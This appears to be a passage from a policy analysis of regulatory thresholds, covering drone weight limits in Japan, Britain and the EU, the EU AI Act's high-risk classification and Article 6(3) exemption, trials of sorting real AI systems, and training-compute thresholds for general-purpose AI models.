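Japan was the first of these authorities to change its weight limit because small drones had improved. On 20 June 2022, its transport ministry, MLIT, lowered the limit for exemption from 200 grams to 100, so DJI's 199-gram Mini lost its exemption. According to the trade site DroneDJ, drones under 200 grams were mostly indoor toys with weak motors when Japan wrote the earlier rule. MLIT's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (2022) explains that some had since improved enough to fly stably outdoors. The ministry also described inappropriate flights in which it could not act because it could not identify the owner.

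Britain took longer and faced more opposition. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Call for Input* (2023) asked whether 250 grams was still the right limit, since lighter drones could enter restricted airspace or collect personal data. Later that year the authority proposed a free online test for everyone who flew a drone under 250 grams, and asked whether to exempt the very lightest drones. Its *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) reports that 70.1% of those who gave a view opposed extending the test. Most opponents considered light drones too harmless to justify it. The sample was lopsided because model aircraft flyers sent in 77% of the online responses. Only 13.8% of them supported the changes, compared with 46.4% of other respondents.

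The authority went ahead with a limit of 100 grams from 1 January 2026. It argued that many highly capable drones now weighed less than 250 grams, and that only 21% of drone users could name the 400-foot height limit without prompting. The test is free and quick, so the authority considered it proportionate. The British decision follows the logic of the earlier worked example, where a threshold added little because a light duty worked fairly well on every system.

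| Drone | Duties in Britain until the end of 2025 | Duties from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 g, no camera | None | None |
| Under 100 g, with camera, not a toy | Registration | None |
| 100 to 249 g, no camera | None | Theory test |
| 100 to 249 g, with camera, not a toy | Registration | Theory test and registration |
| 250 g and over | Theory test and registration | Theory test and registration |

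The change also means that owners of camera drones under 100 grams no longer have to register, and a weight limit has replaced the ambiguous toy exemption. Britain has a third date for Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position in flight. It will apply to camera drones between 100 and 249 grams from 2028.

The EU may follow. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) announced that the Commission would propose registration and identification for all drones above 100 grams. The plan cited disruption at airports, drones flying close to civilian aircraft, and the growing number of unregistered drones. In June EASA circulated a draft that would add an online theory course for pilots of camera drones over 100 grams and extend Remote ID to almost every drone above that weight. A drone with Remote ID would not take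 off until its owner had entered a valid registration number. According to DroneXL, the first changes could apply from mid-2028, and the full scheme would not operate before 2031.

DroneXL objects that registration cannot stop the people who caused the alarm. A hostile state's drone operator will not enter a registration number, and many of the sightings near airports turned out to be planes or stars. This is a strong argument against presenting the change as protection from sabotage. It is weaker against the rest of the Commission's case, which also covers careless flyers, because the police can find a careless owner who has registered. DroneXL also says Britain's sky did not become measurably safer after the change there, but it gives no figures, and less than six months had passed.

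EASA's draft would loosen the rules for professional operators at the same time. National authorities now assess thousands of fairly low-risk flights one by one, and EASA wants to let more operators of such flights declare that they are following a standard scenario instead. It would also let manufacturers do part of the safety assessment once, so that each operator does not have to repeat it. Where many firms use similar equipment for similar flights, this lowers costs without moving the category boundary.

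### Which risks a lighter drone reduces

The 100-gram limit cannot come from the 2015 calculation. A 100-gram drone of the shape the task force assumed would land with about 13 joules, a sixth of the energy the task force used as its threshold. The authorities that lowered the limit were worried about drones near airports, cameras over private gardens, and owners nobody could trace. Weight affects these dangers only indirectly, because light drones used to be too weak to fly far or carry a good camera.

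The Mini therefore reduced the risk of injury from a falling drone but not the other risks. Weight is part of what causes the injury, so a manufacturer could not make a drone lighter without removing some of the danger. But a 249-gram drone with a good camera and stable flight can still go where a heavier one goes, including near a runway, and its pilot was less likely to have taken a test. The redesign was compliance under a rule meant to prevent head injuries, but boundary-gaming under one meant to make pilots competent and traceable.

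Registration was always partly a rule of the second kind. The FAA's task force wanted to link each drone to its owner and teach owners the rules, but it chose which owners to include by calculating how hard their drones would hit if they fell. This mismatch mattered little while nearly all capable drones were heavy. It grew as manufacturers put better cameras, motors and batteries into the same weight, which the limit gave them a reason to do. Better algorithms similarly make training compute a worse proxy for AI capability.

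Regulators could instead attach each duty to the ability that creates the risk, as the camera test does for registration. Japan's ministry identified stable outdoor flight as such an ability but still set its limit in grams, probably because an inspector can weigh a drone more easily than judge how well it flies. Making a useful camera drone under 100 grams should be much harder than making one under 250, so fewer makers will manage it soon. Even DJI's Neo, at 135 grams, is over the new limit.

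## The EU AI Act's categories of use, and trials of sorting real systems into them

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates a system according to what its provider intends it to do, so the same software can carry heavy duties or almost none. The provider is the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Classifying a system therefore usually requires establishing its purpose, whereas an inspector can weigh a drone without knowing what its owner plans to do with it. Researchers have tried to classify hundreds of real AI products this way.

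### The categories and their duties

EU legislators judged the risk of each type of use in the abstract and wrote criteria based on those judgements, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Firms then apply the criteria to their own products.

| Category | What puts a system in it | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A use on a short list, such as social scoring or subliminal manipulation | Nobody may sell or use a system for it | February 2025, with two additions in December 2026 |
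| High-risk, Annex I | Being a safety part of a product, or a product itself, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law | Risk management, good training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, security, monitoring after sale | August 2028 |
| High-risk, Annex III | A listed use in one of eight sensitive areas | The same, usually with registration in an EU database | December 2027 |
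| Transparency duties | Talking to people, generating synthetic content, recognising emotions or sorting people by biometric data | Telling people, and marking synthetic content | August 2026 |
| Everything else | None of the above | Almost none, though the Act encourages voluntary codes | Not applicable |

Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area are high-risk, so software that marks exams qualifies but software that books classrooms does not. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, and only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body.

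A system can belong to two categories. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

In *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Bird & Bird counted 112 articles in the Act, of which 30 concern high-risk systems, only one concerns prohibited practices, and only one concerns transparency duties. Among systems that firms may lawfully sell, duties increase by far the most at the boundary of the high-risk category.

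### Why the 2021 draft left out general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added them later, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

The gap arose from sorting systems by use. Such a law depends on what a provider intends a system to do, and the developer of a large language model can truthfully say it has no particular use in mind. The same model can draft a birthday speech or assess an asylum claim. With only a list of uses, legislators would have had to treat all such models as high-risk because somebody might use one in a court, or none of them because no developer had named courts as an intended use.

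EU legislators gave general-purpose AI models separate duties, with an upper tier for the most capable ones, and kept the use categories for systems built on those models.

### How a listed system escapes the high-risk label

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, but it does not apply to the Annex I route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how a provider should apply this exemption, which they call the filter. The procedure can be summarized in five steps.

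1. *Check the list.* The provider compares the system's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. Having a person approve each decision does not take a system off the list.
2. *Check the task.* The system must meet at least one of four conditions:
   - It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
   - It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report.
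   - It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marks, and does not replace or influence the earlier judgement without proper human review.
   - It does preparatory work, such as indexing files, before anyone assesses the case.
3. *Check for profiling.* Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A listed system that does this is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets.
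4. *Check what it connects to.* If several components together influence a decision about a person, the Commission would classify them as one system. A provider therefore can't escape by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules.
5. *Record the result.* The provider documents its assessment before selling the system and registers the system in the EU database.

The provider decides all this itself, and no official approves the result in advance. A national authority can later ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

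The four conditions that exempt a listed system from the high-risk category are a proxy for whether the software affects the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants providers to read them narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But there is no separate test of how risky a system is, so one that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains, and a harmless listed system that meets none stays high-risk.

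### Formatting job applications and ranking them

Suppose one firm sells a tool that copies names, dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form. Another sells a tool that reads the same CVs and ranks the applicants by predicted performance. Employers use both for recruitment, which Annex III lists, so both providers must continue past the first step.

The formatting tool meets the first condition because a recital in the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. It processes personal data but does not evaluate anyone, so it does not profile people. Its provider writes down this reasoning, registers the tool, and has no further high-risk duties.

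The ranking tool fails at the second step. In the Commission's view, a score or ranking is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of a case is more than preparation. The tool would fail at the third step anyway, because predicting how well a person will work is profiling. The provider can't change this result by telling employers to make the final choice themselves.

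Real products fall between these two. The Commission's examples from schools, visa offices and recruitment suggest how it would treat some features a provider might add to the formatting tool.

| Added feature | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Groups applications by the job applied for | Exempt |
| Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can finish them | Exempt |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk |
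| Hides applications that score below a set level | High-risk |
| Checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies | Possibly exempt |
| Does the same while evaluating each recruiter's personal characteristics | High-risk |

An inspector could confirm most of these features by running a few test CVs through the software. The filter's category is therefore easier to check than those of the blood-pressure wristbands, which depend on what the makers say a number is for.

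However, the filter covers only what the software does. An employer can sort the formatting tool's table by university and reject the bottom half. That may be no fairer than using the ranking tool, but the high-risk duties would not apply.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, before most of the high-risk rules took effect. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later.

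The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators said they delayed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system put on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company sells a single unit of a diagnostic device on 1 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without the new duties, while a rival that launches a day later must meet them all. This notch depends on launch date instead of size, and it rewards firms for launching early and then leaving the design alone. A firm might put off a safety improvement because it would count as a significant change. Software companies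 that update their products every few weeks gain much less from the exemption.

Whether an AI system is high-risk under Annex I depends largely on whether it is a "safety component" of a product. The legislators accepted that the old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify.

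As an exception, an AI system is a safety component whatever its purpose if its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, while software that announces the floors is not. Software meant only to shorten waiting times would also be a safety component if a fault in it could move the lift with the doors open. The provider's stated purpose is therefore not enough to classify the software, although it largely determines a car's SAE level.

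The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

The Omnibus added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They raise the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the information site euaiact.com.

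A provider breaks these bans if it intends the system to produce such material. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A general image generator can therefore fall under the bans even if its maker never mentioned intimate images. Annex III, by contrast, mostly depends on intended purpose, so a system is not high-risk if its intended purpose does not include a listed use.

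In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the duty to register systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption. The legislators kept it, calling registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. The public database will show which condition a provider relies on, but the reasoning will stay in a file that authorities can request.

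### The Commission's guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy (2026), it extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final text by the end of 2026. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

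The draft does settle some practical questions. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet a legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, not for the police, so the system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. The credit scoring category covers natural persons, so it excludes a tool that assesses only companies' creditworthiness, even when a company's owner personally backs the loan.

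These answers help firms classify their products, but they also show that a small difference can change a product's category. For example, a lender's tool could become high-risk if its provider extends it from company accounts to the owner's personal finances.

### Trials of sorting

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, ran a trial while the Act was still a draft. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 106 AI systems from a public library of business uses, such as marketing, purchasing and accounting. appliedAI assessed whether each one was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act would ban it, and whether it was high-risk.

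The trial classified 18% of the systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and 40% were unclear. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. One system might have been prohibited. Results varied widely between business functions. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

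Much of the doubt came from a few phrases. For example, it was unclear what a "safety component" was, and whether a company required to look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" the authorities. The Omnibus has since clarified the first phrase and the draft guidelines the second, so a repeat of the trial should leave fewer systems unclear. The 40% figure therefore describes the drafts rather than the current law. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* also notes that the trial took place before appliedAI could consider the Article 6(3) exemption.

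A larger trial covered 628 German AI start-ups under the Act's final 2024 text. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model with web search to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' public descriptions. Five language models classified each use by majority vote. Two human reviewers checked the labels and changed the ones they thought wrong. Each start-up received the label of its riskiest product.

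The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, and 48.3% were low-risk. None was developing a prohibited system. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The institute concludes that this estimate does not hold for German start-ups.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the Commission's estimate was about applications and the institute counted companies. The start-ups averaged about 3.9 uses each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of the companies would have at least one high-risk use. High-risk uses probably cluster, since a medical start-up tends to make several medical tools, so their real share is probably higher than 7%, though it could still be within the Commission's range. The institute also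 ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, and applying it would lower the figure further.

The language models agreed with the reviewers on 89.6% of the start-ups, but this overstates their reliability because the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding. The models labelled 197 start-ups high-risk. The reviewers rejected 55 of those labels but found no high-risk start-ups that the models had missed. Without human review, the reported share of high-risk start-ups would have been 35%.

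These results suggest that a language model could do an inexpensive first round of sorting, with people checking the systems it marks as high-risk. They are weaker evidence on whether two lawyers would classify a system the same way, because the institute reports how often its reviewers overruled the models but not how often the reviewers disagreed with each other.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how staff who build and manage AI systems handle the categories. They turned the Act into an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched 11 employees use it on their own projects, and the other 67 used it alone.

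Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the same one, which asked whether EU product law required an outside assessment of their product. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of 20 separate laws. In the observed group, several people misread the question on prohibited practices and considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

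Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, not whether the employees chose the right category. They also collected their data before February 2025, when the Commission published its guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Staff at a large company may find the task easier than staff at a small firm would, but these employees worked without help from the colleagues they could normally have asked.

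Language models have also sorted fictional cases. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), 82% of the scenarios that the tested system labelled high-risk were correctly labelled, and it found 88% of all the high-risk ones. It did worse at separating "limited" from "minimal" risk. This may be partly because the benchmark's labels describe limited-risk systems as ones in or near critical areas, whereas the Act ties its transparency duties to features such as chatting with people. The five models in the German trial recognised 140 of the 147 start-ups with those duties.

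| Trial | Who sorted | What they sorted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2023 | appliedAI | 106 business systems, under the drafts | 40% unclear |
| appliedAI Institute | Five language models, then two reviewers | 628 German start-ups | 69 unclassifiable; models and reviewers agreed on 89.6% of the rest |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | 78 employees of one company | Their own AI projects | 21 of the 67 who worked alone had difficulty |
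| *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* | Language models | Written scenarios | 88% of high-risk scenarios found |

Across the trials, central cases such as software that screens job applicants were easy to classify, while the hard cases tended to depend on facts that a product description leaves out. Reviewers in the German trial, for example, could not classify a battery-monitoring platform because it might or might not perform a safety function in critical infrastructure. Software that plans shifts by expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Clearer definitions would not help with cases like these, because somebody would still have to find out how each customer uses the product.

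### What the high-risk label costs

A 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. The appliedAI Institute compares this with the median amount start-ups had raised, which ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million across risk categories. Compliance could therefore take roughly a tenth to a fifth of a typical start-up's total funding to date.

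The memorandum accompanying the Commission's 2021 proposal estimated much lower costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for bringing a system worth €170,000 into compliance, and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate covers. A small company with its first high-risk product has to create procedures from nothing, including a quality management system, while a medical device maker already has most of them and can spread the cost over many products.

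Both estimates predate the final text and the Omnibus, which simplified some of the duties for smaller firms. Nobody can yet check the estimates against actual spending because the duties have not started.

How firms respond to the boundary also depends on how much the label costs. Few providers will remove a popular ranking feature to avoid a cost of €10,000, but many small ones will to avoid €250,000. Small companies with one product therefore have the strongest reason to redesign, while large companies that already have compliance departments have less to gain.

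### Too broad, or too easy to escape

Business groups mostly argue that the high-risk category is too broad. More than 110 companies lobbied for a two-year pause, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The appliedAI Institute also called for a delay. The legislators admitted that the old definition of a safety component could reach too far, which supports the complaint about Annex I. The evidence that Annex III is too broad is thinner. The German trial shows that many start-ups would have high-risk duties, but it can't show that the duties are unnecessary. Many of those companies work in health care, transport or human resources, where mistakes can do serious harm.

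In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations asked the negotiators to remove the exemption that became Article 6(3), because it would let companies decide for themselves whether the high-risk rules applied to them. Lawyers who advise employers consider the exemption much narrower. The law firm McCann FitzGerald writes in its *Employment Spotlight* that it "offers limited relief" for AI used in employment.

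Both can be right. The exemption is narrow on paper, especially for software that deals with individuals, because any profiling rules it out. But a provider that interprets it broadly can sell its system until an authority notices. The duty to register reduces this problem because every provider that claims the exemption has to identify itself. It is unknown how many will do so, and neither appliedAI trial took the exemption into account.

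A provider can avoid even registration by keeping the listed uses out of the system's intended purpose. For example, a company that sells a general document assistant can state that customers must not use it for recruitment. If an employer then uploads 200 CVs and asks for the best ten, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties that follow. Under the Omnibus, the seller does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

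This rule has some justification, because a software company cannot supervise every customer. But it moves the duties from one firm that understands the system to many employers that may not know the duties exist. Authorities would also have to look for violations among those employers, none of which are listed in the database.

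## Measurements of AI models: whether compute and test scores mark off the risky ones

The AI Act's categories of use don't suit general-purpose AI models, whose developers have no particular use in mind, so the Act sorts these models mainly by training compute. This works only if compute separates the models that could cause large-scale harm from the rest.

### Two tiers and two thresholds

The lower tier contains every general-purpose AI model. The Act gives no figure for deciding whether a model can do a wide enough range of tasks, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

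The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, a size that a recital in the Act treats as a sign of generality. Compute and parameter count don't always rank models the same way. In the annex to the guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters has a training compute of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters has 1.3 × 10^23, above it. The threshold is only indicative, so an unusually versatile model below it still counts as general-purpose, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not.

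Providers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the upper tier.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), systemic risk covers large-scale harm such as chemical or biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

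Upper-tier providers must also test their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A model enters or leaves the upper tier in the following ways.

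1. *Notice.* The provider estimates the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, it must keep counting during training and through later updates, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model.
2. *Contesting the presumption.* The provider may argue in its notice that the model is an exception, using evidence such as actual or forecast test scores. It bears the burden of proof, and it can't rely on its safeguards, which the Commission regards as a way of meeting the duties.
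3. *Decision.* The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.
4. *Designation.* The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, data, abilities and users, among other things. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

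A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption for high-risk systems is free of the duties until an authority objects, whereas one that contests the 10^25 presumption must meet them until the Commission agrees. A delay by the Commission therefore costs the provider of a harmless model money, but the duties still apply to dangerous models.

### Estimating the compute of one model

The Commission accepts two main methods of estimating training compute. The hardware method starts from the chips:

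compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

The parameter method starts from the model. Language models learn from text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For many of them, each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to produce a prediction and four to work out the corrections:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

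One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or 1.33 × 10^9 seconds. The chip's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and the Commission assumes that it ran at half that speed. The product is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23.

The Commission worked this example only by the hardware method, but the result can be checked against the parameter method. For a model with a billion parameters, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest dataset in the Commission's other examples. If the developer used 36 trillion tokens, the size of that dataset, the parameter method gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the hardware estimate. The chips may have run well below half speed, or the reported hours may have included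 work that the parameter method leaves out. Both estimates are above 10^23, so the model's category stays the same.

Near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the choice of method could decide a model's category. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A model might come to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.2 × 10^25 by the other. The Commission lets providers choose their method, so the provider could report the lower figure. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean, which would put this model just over the threshold at 1.02 × 10^25.

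The Commission also allows a 30% error in the reported figure, provided the provider believes the estimate is that accurate. A reported 9 × 10^24 can therefore stand for a true 1.17 × 10^25. The 30% margin is ten times the European tolerance for drone weights, and outsiders can't measure a model's compute directly as they can a drone's weight.

The Commission's general rule is that providers must also count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a provider generates 100 artificial training examples for its private use and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs it used to teach this one. Erben and colleagues would also leave out the compute for generating artificial data that the provider could reuse for other models, although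 they acknowledge that a recital in the Act suggests it should count.

### The case for compute

Under the same recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, any threshold should strongly predict a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is the best available measure for this purpose, and Heim developed the argument further in the Joint Research Centre study, which he co-wrote.

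The main evidence for classifying AI models by training compute is that compute tracks ability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token in a text, which is what language models learn to do during pre-training. Compute is less closely related to practical skills: it gives some indication of a model's average result over many tests, but it does not reliably predict the result on any one of them. This matters for regulation because a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, is more like the skill measured by a single test than an average over many.

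Developers also know early how much compute a model's training will use. A large training run needs months of planning and a reserved block of chips, and Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually settle the allocation three to four weeks before training begins. The regulator can therefore learn about a model before anyone can misuse it.

Outsiders can in principle check the compute a developer declares. Cloud companies have records of how long customers used their chips, and a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would stand out. But Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, any right to see those records. They also recommended a protected channel for whistleblowers, which the Office has since opened.

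Training with more compute also costs more, so most small firms fall below the threshold. The research institute Epoch AI infers from Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and estimates that training used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with that budget can afford a compliance department much more easily than start-ups that have a few million euros in total funding and face the high-risk rules.

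Finally, a developer can't easily cut a model's compute without making the model worse, as long as its training methods stay the same. A compute threshold would then do well on Weisbach's test from tax law, because a developer would have to give up much of what customers pay for to escape it.

### Why the link has weakened

Erben and colleagues report that more of the improvement in AI models now comes after pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, and the model's reasoning improved far more than that share would suggest. In an experiment with a much smaller model, researchers raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. An increase that small would rarely move a model over a legal compute threshold.

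Some models also use additional compute when they answer. OpenAI's o1, an early example, reasoned through a question before replying, which improved its answers without adding to its training compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do for a user willing to pay for longer reasoning.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Inflection AI reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2, almost exactly the Act's threshold. It said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on a range of tests, so if the company's statement was accurate, the better model fell below the threshold. Epoch AI suspects that Inflection-2.5 used more compute than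 the company's statement implies.

Compute is therefore better for ranking models from the same year than models from different years. Erben and colleagues conclude that regulators should use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time for closer examination, rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

The last step, from ability to risk, has the least evidence behind it. Erben and colleagues write that researchers still understand this relationship poorly, and that a risky ability can become less dangerous as people build defences against it. Epoch AI's list of models over the threshold includes three that make videos. A very good video generator may help someone deceive the public, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone make a chemical weapon. Its provider still has the same duties as the provider of a language model of the same size, unless it successfully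 contests them.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It names another 22 that it believes fall below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. The list ends around mid-2025 and omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere describes as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of models above the threshold is certainly higher now.

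Epoch AI estimates compute in FLOP for 25 of the 33 models. For the other eight, it infers only that they probably exceed the line, for example because the developer had plenty of chips and the model performed well. Counting the listed models at several compute levels shows how much the size of the upper tier depends on where the line is.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with an estimate at or above it | Total if all eight others exceed it too |
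|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 33 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 14 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 10 |

These counts are rough. Epoch AI considers nine of its estimates precise, and many of the rest come from test scores because developers did not publish enough detail to calculate the compute. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the legal line, though its actual compute was 7.9 × 10^24, below the line. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could change their category.

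The number of models with upper-tier duties may also differ from Epoch AI's count, which covers models wherever their developers sell them and includes one that was still in training. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and this deadline probably applies to most of Epoch AI's list. The Act requires the Commission to publish its own list of upper-tier models, which should be much more accurate than any outside estimate because it would rest on notices from the developers.

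### The debate on raising it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator can examine only a few models thoroughly. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, about one for each model on Epoch AI's list. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

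The office's limited staff is a good reason for it to examine fewer models, but a weaker reason to exempt the other providers from their duties. Under the Act, providers do the testing and risk assessment themselves, and the office can choose which models to check. Staff size would determine the right threshold only if every model in the tier needed a full official evaluation.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. If developers can reach last year's ability with half the compute, a regulator that wants to cover every model with that ability must halve the threshold. Erben and colleagues note that the right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator that wants to learn early about new abilities should raise it as the largest models grow, while one that wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability should lower it, even though it would soon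 cover a very large number of models.

Whichever aim legislators choose, a fixed compute threshold won't achieve it for long. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would offset only about 17 months of growth.

The target of 10 to 20 models is just as hard to meet. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered at most ten of the models on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central forecast of about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its slower scenario gives 10 by 2027, and its faster one gives 80.

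Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the threshold current by reviewing it twice a year or by tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the table fairly well, with between 6 and 14 of the listed models above it. However, a developer planning a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP could fall in or out of the tier depending on what a competitor trained that month. The threshold would also depend on training compute figures, which many competitors keep secret.

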